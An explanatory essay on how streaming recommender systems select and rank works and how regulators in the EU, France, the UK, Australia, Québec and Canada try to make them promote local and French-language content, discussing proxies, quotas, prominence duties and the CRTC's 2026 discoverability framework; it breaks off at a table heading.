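# Making Recommender Systems Serve Cultural Goals Set by Regulators

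## How recommender systems choose, and what regulators want from them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the works a service shows to each user. Netflix uses one to fill its home screen, and Spotify uses one for its shelves of music and podcasts. Engineers build these systems to predict what each person will play. Some governments now also want them to show people more local content. Depending on the law, local content means works from the country, in its language or by one of its communities. Canada's broadcasting regulator adopted a policy with this aim in May 2026, five months after Québec passed its own law.

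Such a policy has to be turned into requirements that a company can implement and an inspector can check. How hard that is depends a good deal on how the software selects and arranges the items on a screen.

### From the catalogue to the screen

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) describes the Netflix homepage that subscribers in the United States see on a television. The catalogue has about 7,000 titles. One is spread across the full width of the page (the "billboard"), and the rest can appear only in the rows underneath. Most activity happens in the top-left block of five rows by five titles, and the vast majority happens within ten by ten. That larger block has a hundred places, so at most 1.4% of the catalogue gets a useful spot on a subscriber's screen at any one time.

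The software has less than a second to fill those places, which is too little time to score every title carefully for every user. Companies therefore split the job into stages, using a quick filter to narrow the choice before scoring the remaining titles more carefully, as Zou and Sun (2025) explain in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*.

The sift is usually called retrieval or candidate generation. A small public example is the app of the pass Culture, a French government programme that gives people aged 15 to 20 a credit to spend on cultural goods and activities such as books, cinema and concerts. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the app searches a catalogue of millions of offers. One neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers, and a second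 does the same for each offer. Training makes the two lists more similar when the user has clicked on the offer. Retrieval then fetches the 1,000 offers whose numbers are closest to the user's. The software removes any that break a business rule, sorts the rest by popularity, and shows up to 60. The most popular candidates therefore come first, although the state funds the app to broaden young people's tastes.

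Commercial services put more work into the ordering. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a discovery shelf on YouTube Music that makes several predictions about each candidate, including the chance of a click and the time the user will spend after clicking. A second model combines the predictions into a single number, the "reward". The software sorts the candidates by reward and fills the shelf, subject to rules about variety. Applying the variety rules is a form of re-ranking, which means reordering a list that already has relevance scores so that it also meets another goal. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization as the usual goals at this stage, and a service could add a cultural goal at the same point.

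A video service must also lay out rows of titles. Netflix has traditionally used one algorithm to pick and order the rows and others to order the titles inside each row. In June 2026, *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described a single model to replace them, which builds the whole page title by title, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. In a live test, it raised the engagement measure that Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24%, one of the company's largest algorithmic gains in recent years. Engineers can still apply business rules. To fix a row of popular games in second position, for example, they block every other choice for that slot, and they could fix a row of Québec films in the same way.

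Some items on the screen are chosen without a prediction. Music services employ editors who compile playlists by hand, users compile many more, and these appear on the home screen beside the automatic ones. The software also uses these playlists as input. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a common task in which a service uses an existing playlist to predict which songs the user would want next. Payment can also affect placement. Dunivin and Smaldino (2025) note in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* that producers sometimes pay music platforms for promotion.

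### What the software predicts

The reward is a record of user behaviour. Wang and colleagues explain that Netflix scores each title on a page by what the user does after seeing it. A series binged in one night scores higher than a film the same person watches for ten minutes, and a title the user abandons gets a negative score. The reward for the page is the sum of these scores. During training, the sign of each score marks the example as a success or a failure, and its size determines how heavily the example counts.

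Even before a regulator gets involved, these signals are proxies, meaning measurable quantities used in place of the goal itself. Netflix wants members to keep subscribing and uses plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for that, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

By Netflix's own standard, its recommender system works. Recommendations account for roughly 80% of viewing on the service. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended whatever is popular, and by 16% if it recommended at random.

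Recommender systems work less well for titles that few people have played. Much of their data about a title comes from who played it and what else those people liked, so they have almost no data about a new one. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. They can compensate by using information about the work itself, such as its synopsis, cast and transcript. For a new song, they can also use the artist's back catalogue, as in *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (2026), but this doesn't help someone releasing a first single.

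Some invented numbers show what thin data does to a ranking. Suppose people play a typical title 2% of the times they see it. A new local film has had 50 showings and 5 plays, a rate of 10%. A hit series has had a million showings and 50,000 plays, a rate of 5%. Fifty showings are very little to go on, so a careful statistician blends each title's record with the typical rate, giving the typical rate the weight of, say, 1,000 showings:

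- Film: (5 + 20) / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 2.4%
- Series: (50,000 + 20) / (1,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 5.0%

The system ranks the series first. The film may be the better pick, but at a low rank it is rarely shown, so the evidence that could raise its rank builds up slowly.

This caution has some justification. In one test on films with little user data, *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that plain popularity ranking scored a top-ten hit rate of 0.268, against 0.008 for the paper's own more elaborate method. Netflix's engineers build some of this caution into their new homepage model by training it partly on randomly drawn titles that they label as failures. A rarely shown title appears far more often among these than among the successes, so its estimated value drops. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as a popularity prior, which stops noise from pushing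 obscure titles to the top.

This result is called popularity bias, the tendency of recommender systems to favour popular works because those works generate most of the data. A feedback loop reinforces it, as recommendations shape what people play and those plays train the next recommendations. The classic demonstration is the Music Lab experiment of 2006. According to Dunivin and Smaldino, songs that started out on the landing page were far more likely to be played, largely regardless of quality, and the early plays then made them even more visible. Recommendations can end up concentrated on a few artists, as in the playlist task above, where 10% of the artists received 80% of the recommendations.

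Better engineering partly reduces the bias toward popular titles. In early 2025, Netflix ran a 60-day experiment with more than 8.5 million people, freezing the recommender for one group of subscribers while continuing to improve it for another. Aridor and colleagues found that the improvements shifted recommendations and plays away from the top 5% of titles, mostly to titles between the median and that top group. Total viewing rose by 0.37%. Recommendations and plays hardly changed for the bottom half of the catalogue, because those titles still produce too little data.

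A regulator would want to know where local works fall on that curve. A moderately successful Québec series might gain from ordinary technical progress with no rule at all, while a documentary in a minority language with a few hundred plays probably would not. (Whether recommenders disfavour local works in particular is a separate empirical question.)

### Why a regulator might object anyway

A regulator can object to a recommendation even when the prediction was right and the subscriber is happy with the choice. The reward adds up what individual people did with individual titles, and that sum leaves out some of what cultural policy seeks. A series that half the country has watched gives people something in common, which the same number of plays scattered over a thousand series would not. A language survives if enough young people keep hearing and using it, but no single viewer's choice makes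 a visible difference to that. Local film-makers need work this year if there are to be local films in five years.

Official texts state similar aims. Canada's regulator, the CRTC (2026), cites the development of Canadian expression, the employment that broadcasting brings, and the equitable discoverability of French-language programmes. The preamble to *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (2025) links what young people watch, hear and read to their attachment to the Québec nation and its culture. Mathieu Lacombe, the minister who introduced the bill, said that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French language content*, 2025).

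What viewers choose depends partly on what the screen shows them. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user plays it. This influence is the best answer to the reasonable objection that viewers should just have what they choose. Foreign streaming services told the CRTC that they already take steps to make Canadian content discoverable, and most opposed prescriptive rules.

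That figure should be interpreted cautiously because the starting chance is tiny. The same study compares users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't get the recommendation. Showing the title by itself explains only 6.8% of the difference in plays. Another 51.3% arises because the targeted users were already more likely to play it, and 41.9% because recommendations work better on people the title suits. A rule that pushes local films at everyone would rely mainly on the effect of showing the title, which is the smallest of the three.

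The mix of titles on the screen can also change without anyone intending it. When Netflix tested its new homepage model, the balance shifted between new and established titles and between television and films. Wang and colleagues had not optimized for either shift and say that both need investigation. If the share of local works had fallen in the same way, the engagement figures could still have looked excellent.

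### A goal, a proxy and an optimizer

This makes the regulator's task a problem of specification. Nobody can write "keep French alive" into a ranking system, so the regulator picks a proxy, for instance the percentage of titles in French, and puts that into a rule. A company with its own goal then optimizes under the rule. In symbols, it chooses a way of filling its catalogue and screens, π, so as to

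maximize R(π) subject to M(π) ≥ m

where R is the company's reward, M is the regulator's proxy and m is the required level. The regulator's actual goal does not appear anywhere in the expression. Among all the ways of reaching m, the company has reason to take the one that costs it least, whatever that does to the goal. If M counts titles in the catalogue, a batch of cheap old films that never surface on anyone's screen will do. This requires no bad faith.

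The French app's team uses a proxy of this kind to report to the Ministry of Culture. It scores each recommendation for novelty, up to 6.5 points: 2.5 for a category new to the user, 2 for a new type of venue, and smaller amounts for a new subcategory, venue or genre. The score is a sensible summary of "broader horizons", but it is the same whether a teenager ignores the recommendation or follows it to a first night at the opera. This does little harm when the score is used only for reporting, but it would matter more if the ministry tied the app's funding to it.

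Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first noticed in monetary policy that statistical regularities broke down once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar general form.

Proxies tend to fail under optimization, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they need not, since the outcome depends on the measure, the choices open to the optimizer and the setting. The cultural case also differs from the textbook one, in which the optimizer pushes the measure as high as possible. A streaming service wants only to meet the regulator's threshold cheaply, so the features of the goal most at risk are those that cost money and that the proxy leaves out.

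### In the catalogue, shown, noticed, played

Much of the confusion about proxies in this field comes from failing to distinguish four facts about a work: whether it is in the catalogue, whether it is shown to a user, whether the user notices it, and whether the user plays it. When someone is browsing, each is a condition for the next, though a search can skip the middle two.

The gap between the catalogue and the screen is the 1.4% calculated above. Even an item counted as "shown" may not have been seen. Spotify's podcast discovery shelf holds up to 20 cards that the user must scroll through, and *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that a card's rank has a large effect on whether anyone sees it. Some logs may count a show in eighteenth place as recommended even if it never reached the visible part of the screen.

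For the gap between shown and noticed there is eye-tracking evidence. In a study with 87 participants, each person picked one film from each of a series of Netflix-like screens with ten rows. The researchers shuffled the order of the rows, so a difference between the first film in one row and the first film in another mostly reflects position. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed 2,375 of these screens:

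| | First film, top row | First film, sixth row |
|---|---|---|
| Screens where the participant looked at it | 2,157 (90.8%) | 1,363 (57.4%) |
| Screens where the participant chose it | 101 | 47 |
| Choices per screen where the participant looked | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The film in the top row got about twice as many clicks, mostly because people looked at it more often. Those who looked were also more likely to click on it, but that difference was not statistically significant for this pair of positions. Fewer than one look in twenty led to a choice.

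Participants looked at the top row's title on only about a quarter of screens, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that the label "Canadian films" will influence what people choose. *Riding the Carousel* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings to find where people look first. They usually started with the top-left film, and almost never with the third row or the fourth and fifth films of the first two rows. People at home may well look at less, because they can give up, while the participants had to choose something on every screen.

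The law has begun to draw some of these distinctions. The Québec act requires the minister to monitor the presence, discoverability and consumption of French-language works. Presence refers to whether a work is in the catalogue and consumption to whether it is played, so "discoverability" has to cover both whether it is shown and whether it is noticed. The CRTC likewise defines discoverable content as available and visible to audiences, including people who are not looking for it. It also concedes that there is no standard, widely accepted way to measure either availability or visibility.

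## Choosing the form of the obligation

A legislature can regulate at several points between a film's funding and a viewer's choice of what to watch. It can reserve a share of airtime or of a catalogue for local content, require services to display that content prominently or spend money on producing it, or set a target for how much of it people play. It can also bargain with each company separately. The choice matters for a recommender system because each kind of rule fixes one thing and leaves the company free to optimize the rest.

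### Reserving a share

Airtime quotas come from television. The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which sets minimum rules for television and streaming in all member states, still contains one. Article 16 requires broadcasters, "where practicable", to reserve a majority of their transmission time for European works, not counting news, sport, games and advertising. A quota suits television because a channel shows everyone the same thing at the same moment. An hour of local drama reaches everybody who is tuned in, and an inspector can check compliance from the programme listings alone. However, the broadcaster still chooses the schedule, and it loses very little by showing these works when few people are watching, such as at three in the morning.

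A streaming service has no schedule to divide up. The nearest equivalent would be a share of impressions, where an impression is one showing of one work to one user, but only the company has the records to count them. When the EU revised the directive in 2018, it regulated the catalogue instead. Article 13 requires on-demand services to have "at least a 30% share of European works in their catalogues" and to give those works prominence. Under the European Commission's 2020 guidelines, the share is counted in titles, a season of a series counts as one title, and each national catalogue has to reach 30% separately. Services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt. The directive gives the Commission until 19 December 2026 to evaluate it and, where appropriate, propose changes, but the EU's legislature would have to approve any change to the 30%.

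Member states may require more than the ordinary 30% share of European works. France's decree of June 2021 on on-demand services sets catalogue shares of 60% for European works and 40% for works originally in French. These shares bind only services established in France, since EU law puts a service under the rules of the country where it is based. Netflix runs its European business from the Netherlands, so it is subject to the 30% share and not the French ones.

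A catalogue quota is practical because anyone with a list of titles and their origins can check it, but it does not restrict how the service ranks those titles. If 2,100 of the 7,000 titles on Netflix in the United States were European, the service would meet a 30% quota even if American titles filled all 100 of the useful places on a subscriber's home page.

A percentage also has two ends, and a company can work on either. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online...*, makes this objection to the proportion rule that Québec's new act allows. Geist, a law professor and a critic of the act, expects services to cut English-language titles to reach the required share of French ones. Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive would be. A service has 7,000 titles, of which 700 are in French, and the rule requires 30%. It can get there in two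 pure ways:

- Only buying French titles: (700 + 2,000) / (7,000 + 2,000) = 30%
- Only dropping other titles: 700 / (7,000 − 4,667) ≈ 30%

The cheapest way to comply probably includes deleting some titles, because at a 30% threshold, dropping seven non-French titles brings a company as close to compliance as buying three French ones. No company would delete two thirds of its catalogue, but each deletion reduces viewers' choice without adding anything to French culture.

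The objection is a good one against percentages, but it has less force against the act as a whole, which lets the government fix a "quantity or proportion". A minimum of 2,700 French titles would require this service to add 2,000 more, and it could not comply by deleting titles instead. However, a number that Netflix could manage might ruin a small specialist service, so the government would need to set different numbers for different classes of company, which the act also allows.

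### Making works and apps prominent

Article 13 of the EU directive requires prominence for European works in addition to its 30% quota, but does not define prominence. The directive's preamble gives examples: a section for European works that users can reach from the home page, a way to search for them, their use in advertising campaigns, or a minimum percentage of European works among the titles promoted in banners. France had already set a more concrete requirement in a 2010 decree, which a 2021 decree replaced. The 2010 decree required services to give a substantial part of the home page to European or French-language works, and to present them with something more visible than a title, such as images or trailers.

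Unlike a catalogue quota, a duty of this kind can apply directly to the ranking. It can also remain in force when the screen is redesigned, because it does not depend on a particular layout. But the duty is vague. A row called "European films" in sixth position would match the preamble's first example reasonably well, yet participants in the eye-tracking study by Kang and colleagues often did not look that far down. Article 13 does not specify whether that row is good enough, and a personalized service may show it second to some subscribers and twentieth to others.

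Some countries have regulated the level above, where viewers choose which app to open. The clearest case is the United Kingdom's Media Act 2024, which covers "television selection services", the software on a smart television, streaming stick or set-top box through which people pick an app or programme. These services must give an "appropriate" degree of prominence to designated apps from public service broadcasters, such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX. The government designates the devices and platforms that the duty binds, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, must produce a code of practice explaining how to comply. Broadcasters had pressed for "significant" instead, but Parliament kept "appropriate", so much of the duty's strength depends on Ofcom's guidance.

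The British rule promotes services rather than individual works, so it does not limit what Netflix recommends once a viewer opens it. This makes sense if the main danger is that people cannot find the national broadcaster among forty tiles on a screen, and it avoids having to classify individual films. It does much less where viewers have already settled on foreign services. *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA* (Beaudoin, Duhaime et al., 2026), the second report of a committee advising Québec's culture minister, puts the share of viewing time spent on Québec platforms at 0.6% for children aged 2 to 11 and 0.3% for those aged 12 to 17. A better tile might double those shares, but they would still be below 2%.

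### Requiring money

Australia's law for streaming services requires them to invest in local programmes but does not regulate how they rank them. Parliament passed it in November 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026 to services with at least a million Australian subscribers. They must invest either 10% of their total programme expenditure for Australia or 7.5% of their Australian revenue in new Australian drama, children's programmes, documentaries, arts and educational programmes. The expenditure option is lower for any service that spends less than three quarters of its Australian revenue on programmes for Australia. For example, a service that earns A$1 billion in Australia and spends A$500 million on programmes for Australia would owe A$50 million under the expenditure option and A$75 million under the revenue option.

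France combines its catalogue shares with a spending duty. Subscription services must put at least 20% of their French revenue into European and French production. The duty also applies to foreign companies that target French viewers, because Article 13 lets member states collect contributions across borders. Netflix, for example, is not bound by France's 40% catalogue share but still pays towards French production.

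The case for a spending duty starts with production, since a work that nobody finances cannot appear in a catalogue. Local crews get paid whether or not the series is a hit, and auditors have long experience of checking expenditure. Where the money must go to new works, as in Australia, companies cannot comply by buying cheap old films. A company that has paid for a series also has some commercial reason to show it to people.

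Having paid for a programme gives a service less reason to promote it than it might seem, because the money is spent whether or not anyone watches. When the recommender chooses what to show a viewer, it compares the new Australian drama with everything else by predicted reward, and the production budget does not enter the calculation. A service could fund a fine documentary and rarely recommend it without breaking the law. The funding duty also gives a company a strong reason to commission the Australian programmes most likely to sell abroad, which may not be the ones Australians most want made.

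### Setting the result

An outcome target would set the consumption share, the percentage of plays or hours that goes to local content. None of the European, British and Australian rules above contains one, but some Canadian officials are sympathetic to the idea. Patterson (2025), in *Following the path of Bill 109*, recounts that the federal cabinet told the CRTC in November 2023 to give priority to "outcome-based regulations" where it chooses to regulate. In 2024, Québec's French language commissioner recommended that platforms be required to meet quantifiable targets for showcasing original French content. Those targets would apply to what platforms display, the step before consumption.

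Requiring a result is attractive because it leaves the method to the people who know the system. Netflix's engineers have a better idea than civil servants whether a row, a trailer or a change in the ranking will get a Québec film watched. A target for plays would also stop services from meeting their obligation with works that sit unseen in a catalogue.

A viewing target is hard for a company to meet reliably because it controls what it shows but only influences what people choose. In the Netflix estimates from Zielnicki and colleagues, showing a title explained only a small part of the difference in plays. A service might place local films generously and still miss its target because local producers had a poor year. It would then have to push the films harder at people who had already declined them, or start them automatically and count the minutes before viewers turned them off. A target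 for exposure, meaning impressions weighted by position, avoids most of this because it holds the company responsible only for its own decisions. It requires access to the company's logs, which is probably part of why catalogue quotas are popular.

### Québec's law of powers

Québec's legislature chose to keep most of these options open. The Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec, known as Bill 109 before it became law, contains few complete obligations but many powers to create them. Members of the National Assembly adopted the bill unanimously. The official text from the Québec Official Publisher dates the adoption to 11 December 2025 and assent, the formal step that turns a bill into a statute, to 12 December. Blakes, a Canadian law firm, and *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate Discoverability of French-Language Cultural Content*, from the law firm Fasken, both say the bill passed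 on 12 December.

The act did not come into force on either date. It takes effect on the date or dates the government sets, and in late August 2026 Geist reported that it was still not in force and that the government still had to write regulations and set up an oversight office. The quota was still undecided in early September. When Lacombe introduced the bill in May 2025, he said that regulations on the proportion of French-language content would follow within 18 months. Counted from adoption, that period ends in June 2027, but the act contains no such deadline.

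The law covers platforms that offer video, music or other audio online, whether free or paid, and platforms that provide access to other companies' services. It also covers makers of televisions and of devices that connect to them. The government can add other kinds of online cultural content by regulation. *Loi affirmant la souveraineté culturelle du Québec* (Lacombe, 2025), the minister's memorandum asking cabinet to approve the bill, described a draft that left out social media. The adopted text exempts only platforms whose main purpose is to offer Indigenous content. The province's association of film and television producers welcomed amendments that removed loopholes for some types of platform, according to Cartt.ca's *Quebec legislature adopts law mandating French-language content discoverability on streaming platforms*.

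Platforms that meet certain criteria must register with the minister, but a regulation has yet to set those criteria, so it isn't yet known which companies will have to register. If a company that should register does not, the minister can register it after giving it at least 30 days to respond. The company can ask for a review and then go to the Administrative Tribunal of Québec. Beaudoin and colleagues want the government to treat registration as a priority because several of the other obligations depend on it.

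The core of the act is section 20, which lists what the government may lay down by regulation:

- what counts as original French-language cultural content
- the quantity or proportion of such content, or of content available in a French version, that platforms must offer
- the same for content accessible to people with disabilities
- discoverability duties, including on "content recommendation, promotion or display"
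- metadata standards, metadata being structured information attached to a work, such as its language
- exceptions

The government can set different standards for video, music and other audio, and for different classes of company. Lacombe's memorandum raises the possibility of regulating one sector at a time. The advisory committee favours a gradual approach because music, books, video and games work differently.

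"Recommendation" is the important word in that list for a recommender system. The government could use it to require, say, that a fifth of the impressions in a service's personalized rows go to French-language works. None of the European quotas contains such a rule. The list seems to cover only what platforms offer and how they recommend, promote and display it, not what people play, so it would be hard to base a regulation fixing a share of plays on it. The minister must, however, monitor consumption and report on it at least every three years.

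The government could also promote one of the two kinds of content in the second item without helping the other. A dubbed American series is "available in a French version", so if the government sets its number for that category alone, a company could comply by paying for dubbing, and Québec producers would gain nothing.

### Screens and devices

Chapter III of the act requires platforms and manufacturers to make sure users can easily set the interface to French. The adopted version is milder than the bill as tabled, which would have let the government require French by default.

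Two further duties resemble those in the British law. Manufacturers, and platforms that carry other companies' services, must give access to platforms that meet criteria for the presence and discoverability of French-language content. Television makers must also give access to viewing platforms that the government names, if a public body or non-profit organization runs them and most of their content is originally in French. Télé-Québec, the province's public broadcaster, is the obvious candidate. The government may set conditions for the visibility of all these platforms, and manufacturers may not charge for complying.

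Without the ban on charging, a manufacturer could comply with a prominence duty and still charge the broadcaster for the placement. The device is also a sensible place to intervene. Lacombe's memorandum cites a survey in which 84% of French-speaking 12- to 17-year-olds who watch streaming platforms do so on a connected television. But the memorandum explicitly rejects gathering all French-language content on one platform. Its aim is for people to find some on whichever services they use, so the government also needs to impose duties that apply within the foreign services.

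### Bargaining over equivalents

A company whose platform has to register can ask the minister to sign an agreement replacing obligations in the act or its regulations with "substitute measures", which must achieve the act's objectives "in a manner that is at least equivalent". The government has to approve each agreement, and none can last more than four years (the bill as tabled allowed five). A public register shows which provisions no longer apply to the company and what applies instead. The minister can end the agreement if the company disobeys an order, incurs a penalty or commits an offence under the act.

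This is the most careful form of negotiated commitment, and it suits a service whose business does not fit the general rule. A specialist in Japanese animation, for instance, could not fill a third of its catalogue with original French works but might pay for subtitles or promote a Québec animation festival. Lacombe presented it as flexibility for businesses that cannot meet the standard measures and insisted that it was "not an open door to avoiding obligations", as BNN Bloomberg reported.

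How easily companies can avoid the obligation through substitute measures depends on the meaning of "equivalent". Under the act, money received through these measures goes into a fund that supports French-language production online and its discoverability, so the act clearly allows for companies paying instead of complying. Someone will have to decide how large a payment is equivalent to a row on the home page, because the act doesn't set a rate. Funding new films and displaying films prominently also serve different parts of the goal. Beaudoin and colleagues support the mechanism but warn that it must not allow inadequate compromises or replace regulation.

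A minister has more to bargain with once a demanding regulation is in force, because a company that rejects the minister's offer must then obey the regulation. Without one, the company can walk away and lose nothing. Plante (2026), in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*, reported a version of this weaker position from that year's election campaign. Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, leader of the Parti Québécois, promised to negotiate with the large platforms to get close to Europe's 30%. He spoke of meetings and win-win solutions, and did not mention penalties. Such talks might produce something quickly, and a friendly company might even do more than a rule would have required, but the province would be relying on the companies' goodwill.

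### A right to discover

The act also adds a section to Québec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms that gives every person a right to the discoverability of, and access to, original French-language cultural content, "to the extent and according to the standards provided for by law". This section, too, is not yet in force.

The advisory committee's first report, in 2024, had made a bolder proposal, which was to let people sue, individually or collectively, the state or anyone else who unreasonably limited their access to French-language works or the discoverability of those works. This is an unusual answer to the problem of proxies. The law would have stated the goal and left the means open, with no threshold for a company to tune its catalogue to. A judge would have decided case by case whether a service had fallen short.

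Cabinet considered relying on such a right alone but rejected the idea. Lacombe's memorandum gives two reasons. Regulations would give companies more precise rules, and the government, not the courts, would determine what the right contains. Both are fair points. Somebody has to choose a measurable proxy for "reasonable access", and it is better for a regulator to choose one in advance than for a company to guess and a judge to correct the guess five years later.

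According to the memorandum, a person could sue a company covered by the act to stop a violation, obtain compensation and, where the violation was unlawful and intentional, win punitive damages. But until regulations define what a service must do, a claimant would struggle to show that it had failed to do it.

### Who may regulate

All of this assumes Québec has the power to act. As Blakes points out, Canadian case law firmly places broadcasting under federal jurisdiction, and since 2023 the federal Broadcasting Act has explicitly covered online streaming. Geist therefore considers Québec's act unconstitutional. He predicts that a challenge will follow if it takes effect, and that the federal government will almost surely support it.

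Québec replies that it is legislating about culture and language. The province has long passed laws on books, cinema, music and the use of French in commerce, and the act's preamble claims the same authority "regardless of the technological means". Lacombe's memorandum adds the political argument that the federal law does not guarantee that Ottawa will take Québec's particular situation into account, and that a future Parliament could repeal it. The memorandum also points to Belgium, where the language communities control cultural matters and the federal authority controls telecommunications.

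The Belgian example shows that such a division can work, but it has no bearing on what Canada's constitution permits. Québec's case is probably stronger for some parts of the act than for others. Requiring television menus to be available in French closely resembles the province's existing rules on the language of commerce. Setting a minimum share of French titles on a national streaming service, or regulating how it recommends them, looks more like broadcasting regulation. If a court divided the act along that line, Québec would keep the menu requirement but lose the provisions that affect recommender systems.

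The advisory committee had seen this difficulty, and Patterson notes that its 2024 report recommended negotiating an agreement with Ottawa to coordinate the two sets of rules. The act instead asserts provincial power without one. It also faces pressure over trade. Geist writes that Canada's ambassador to the United States confirmed that the two countries' trade dispute included French-language content levels on American streaming services, and that the US trade representative had reportedly raised Québec's act directly.

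The table below shows which of the four facts about a work each instrument covers. For streaming services, every numerical requirement now in force applies to the catalogue or to spending on it. The laws' requirements beyond that are qualitative.

| Instrument and law | Catalogue | Shown | Noticed | Played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airtime quota: EU directive, Article 16 (television only) | – | Majority of airtime | – | – |
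| Catalogue quota: EU directive, Article 13 | 30% European | – | – | – |
| Catalogue quota: French decree of 2021 | 60% European, 40% originally French | – | – | – |
| Prominence of works: EU directive, Article 13 | – | Duty without a number | Duty without a number | – |
| Prominence of apps: UK Media Act 2024 | – | "Appropriate", for apps only | "Appropriate", for apps only | – |
| Spending duty: Australian streaming law | 10% of expenditure or 7.5% of revenue, for new works | – | – | – |
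| Outcome target: no law above | – | – | – | No number |
| Québec's act: possible regulations, none reported by September 2026 | Quantity or proportion | Recommendation and display duties | Promotion duties | Monitoring only |
| Negotiated commitment: Québec's substitute measures, not in force in late August 2026 | "At least equivalent" | "At least equivalent" | "At least equivalent" | – |

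## Canada's discoverability rules, 2023 to 2026

Canada's federal government has gone further towards regulating recommendation itself than the others discussed so far. Parliament created a duty to recommend Canadian works in 2023, and the CRTC published a framework for applying it in May 2026. But in late August 2026 streaming services still had no specific discoverability rule to follow, and none appears to have come into force since.

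### The duty to recommend and the algorithm ban

The Online Streaming Act came into force on 27 April 2023. It extended the Broadcasting Act of 1991, a law for radio, television and cable, to "online undertakings", services that transmit programmes over the internet. In the text published by Justice Canada, paragraph 3(1)(r) requires these services to "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. It also requires any "means of control of the programming" they use to produce results that let people discover Canadian programming. This plausibly covers ranking algorithms, which would then be judged by their results.

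The paragraph contains no number and is one of many policy objectives the CRTC must implement. The CRTC does so mainly through orders, which can set conditions on "the showcasing and the discoverability of Canadian programs". An order can bind every service, a class of services or a single company. The CRTC must publish a draft of each order and let companies and other interested people comment. It can also require companies to provide information, including audience figures that do not identify individuals.

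The law does not cover most of what people upload to social media. The CRTC can extend it to some uploads by regulation, after considering whether they earn money, whether a broadcaster has already carried them and whether they have an international identifier. A commercially released song is therefore a likely candidate, unlike a family's holiday video.

Parliament barred the CRTC from using its discoverability power to make an order "that would require the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code". The CRTC can still choose the measure M and the required level m, but the company chooses π, its way of filling the screens.

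An order to give French-language works 10% of the impressions in the top three rows would set a result, which a company could reach by re-ranking, picking titles by hand or buying French-language films that more people want to see. An order to add 0.2 to the score of every French-language work before sorting would prescribe the method, so the ban would almost certainly rule it out. Other cases are less clear, such as an order to show every new Canadian film a minimum number of times, which would specify no code but could be programmed in only a limited number of ways. The courts have not yet had a discoverability order to interpret.

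The ban on writing algorithms into orders makes sense for engineering reasons. To write such an order, a regulator would need to understand the system as well as the company's engineers do, and it would have to amend the order whenever they changed the system. Netflix's new homepage model, made public a month after the CRTC's framework, has no separate step for ranking rows, so an order specifying how to rank them would have started to go out of date within weeks.

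The drawback is that the CRTC must now rely on measuring results, because it cannot prescribe code and then inspect it. It has conceded that no accepted method exists for defining and counting those results. The ban also protects companies less than they might expect, since a demanding enough result forces them to change their ranking even if the order never mentions it. And because the ban covers only orders made under the discoverability power, it does not stop the CRTC from asking how a ranking system works.

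### The framework of May 2026

The CRTC opened its consultation in January 2025, received 135 written submissions and heard 66 parties at a three-week hearing that summer. It published the resulting framework, Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2026-95, on 21 May 2026. The framework covers both music and video. Mondaq's law-firm summary, *A Stream of New Policies*, points out that it contains no immediate obligations, because those have to come through later orders.

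The CRTC's definition of discoverability is demanding because it requires works to be visible even to people who are not looking for them. A service with every Canadian film and an excellent search box could still fall short, because search mainly helps people who already know what they want. To reach everyone else, the service has to use its home page, recommendations and playlists.

The CRTC expects everyone in the industry to work towards three outcomes. Audiences should easily find and play a full range of Canadian and Indigenous works, including works in French, English and Indigenous languages. Services should present and promote those works prominently. Services should also measure transparently how available, prominent and popular the works are, and whether their own efforts make a difference.

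The policy gives examples of suitable steps, all optional. A service could let users filter for works originally in French, or for anything available in French. A smart TV maker could promote local stations' apps. A platform could give Canadian works equitable access to prominent impressions in its carousels and featured slots. The CRTC also lists possible metrics, from catalogue counts to viewing time, and companies may propose others.

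Its most pointed guidance is that services should not confine Canadian works to "Canada-specific silos", such as rows, categories or playlists reserved for them. A Québec thriller, for example, should also appear alongside other thrillers.

This guidance matters more for recommender systems than anything else in the policy. A company can easily add a row called "Canadian films" without changing the ranking in any other row, but the new row may have little effect if it sits far down the page, where participants in the eye-tracking study often did not look. A Canadian film placed among the thrillers is ranked against them on predicted reward. If it ranks low, the company can make it more visible there only by changing the ranking or reserving a place for it. The CRTC can therefore influence the ranking without requiring a particular algorithm.

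Compliance is harder to check when recommendations are personalized. Anyone can see a dedicated row of Canadian titles, but if every subscriber gets a different row of thrillers, only the company's logs can show how often Canadian ones appear. The CRTC wants services to present Canadian works "equitably in relation to other content" but provides no formula. Suppose 8% of a service's thrillers are Canadian and they account for 3% of thriller viewing. The service could defend either 8% or 3% of thriller impressions as an equitable share for them.

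### A four-stage cycle

The CRTC plans to put the outcomes into practice through conditions of service, the binding requirements that it sets for an individual broadcaster or streaming service. It has laid out four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Position in early December 2026 |
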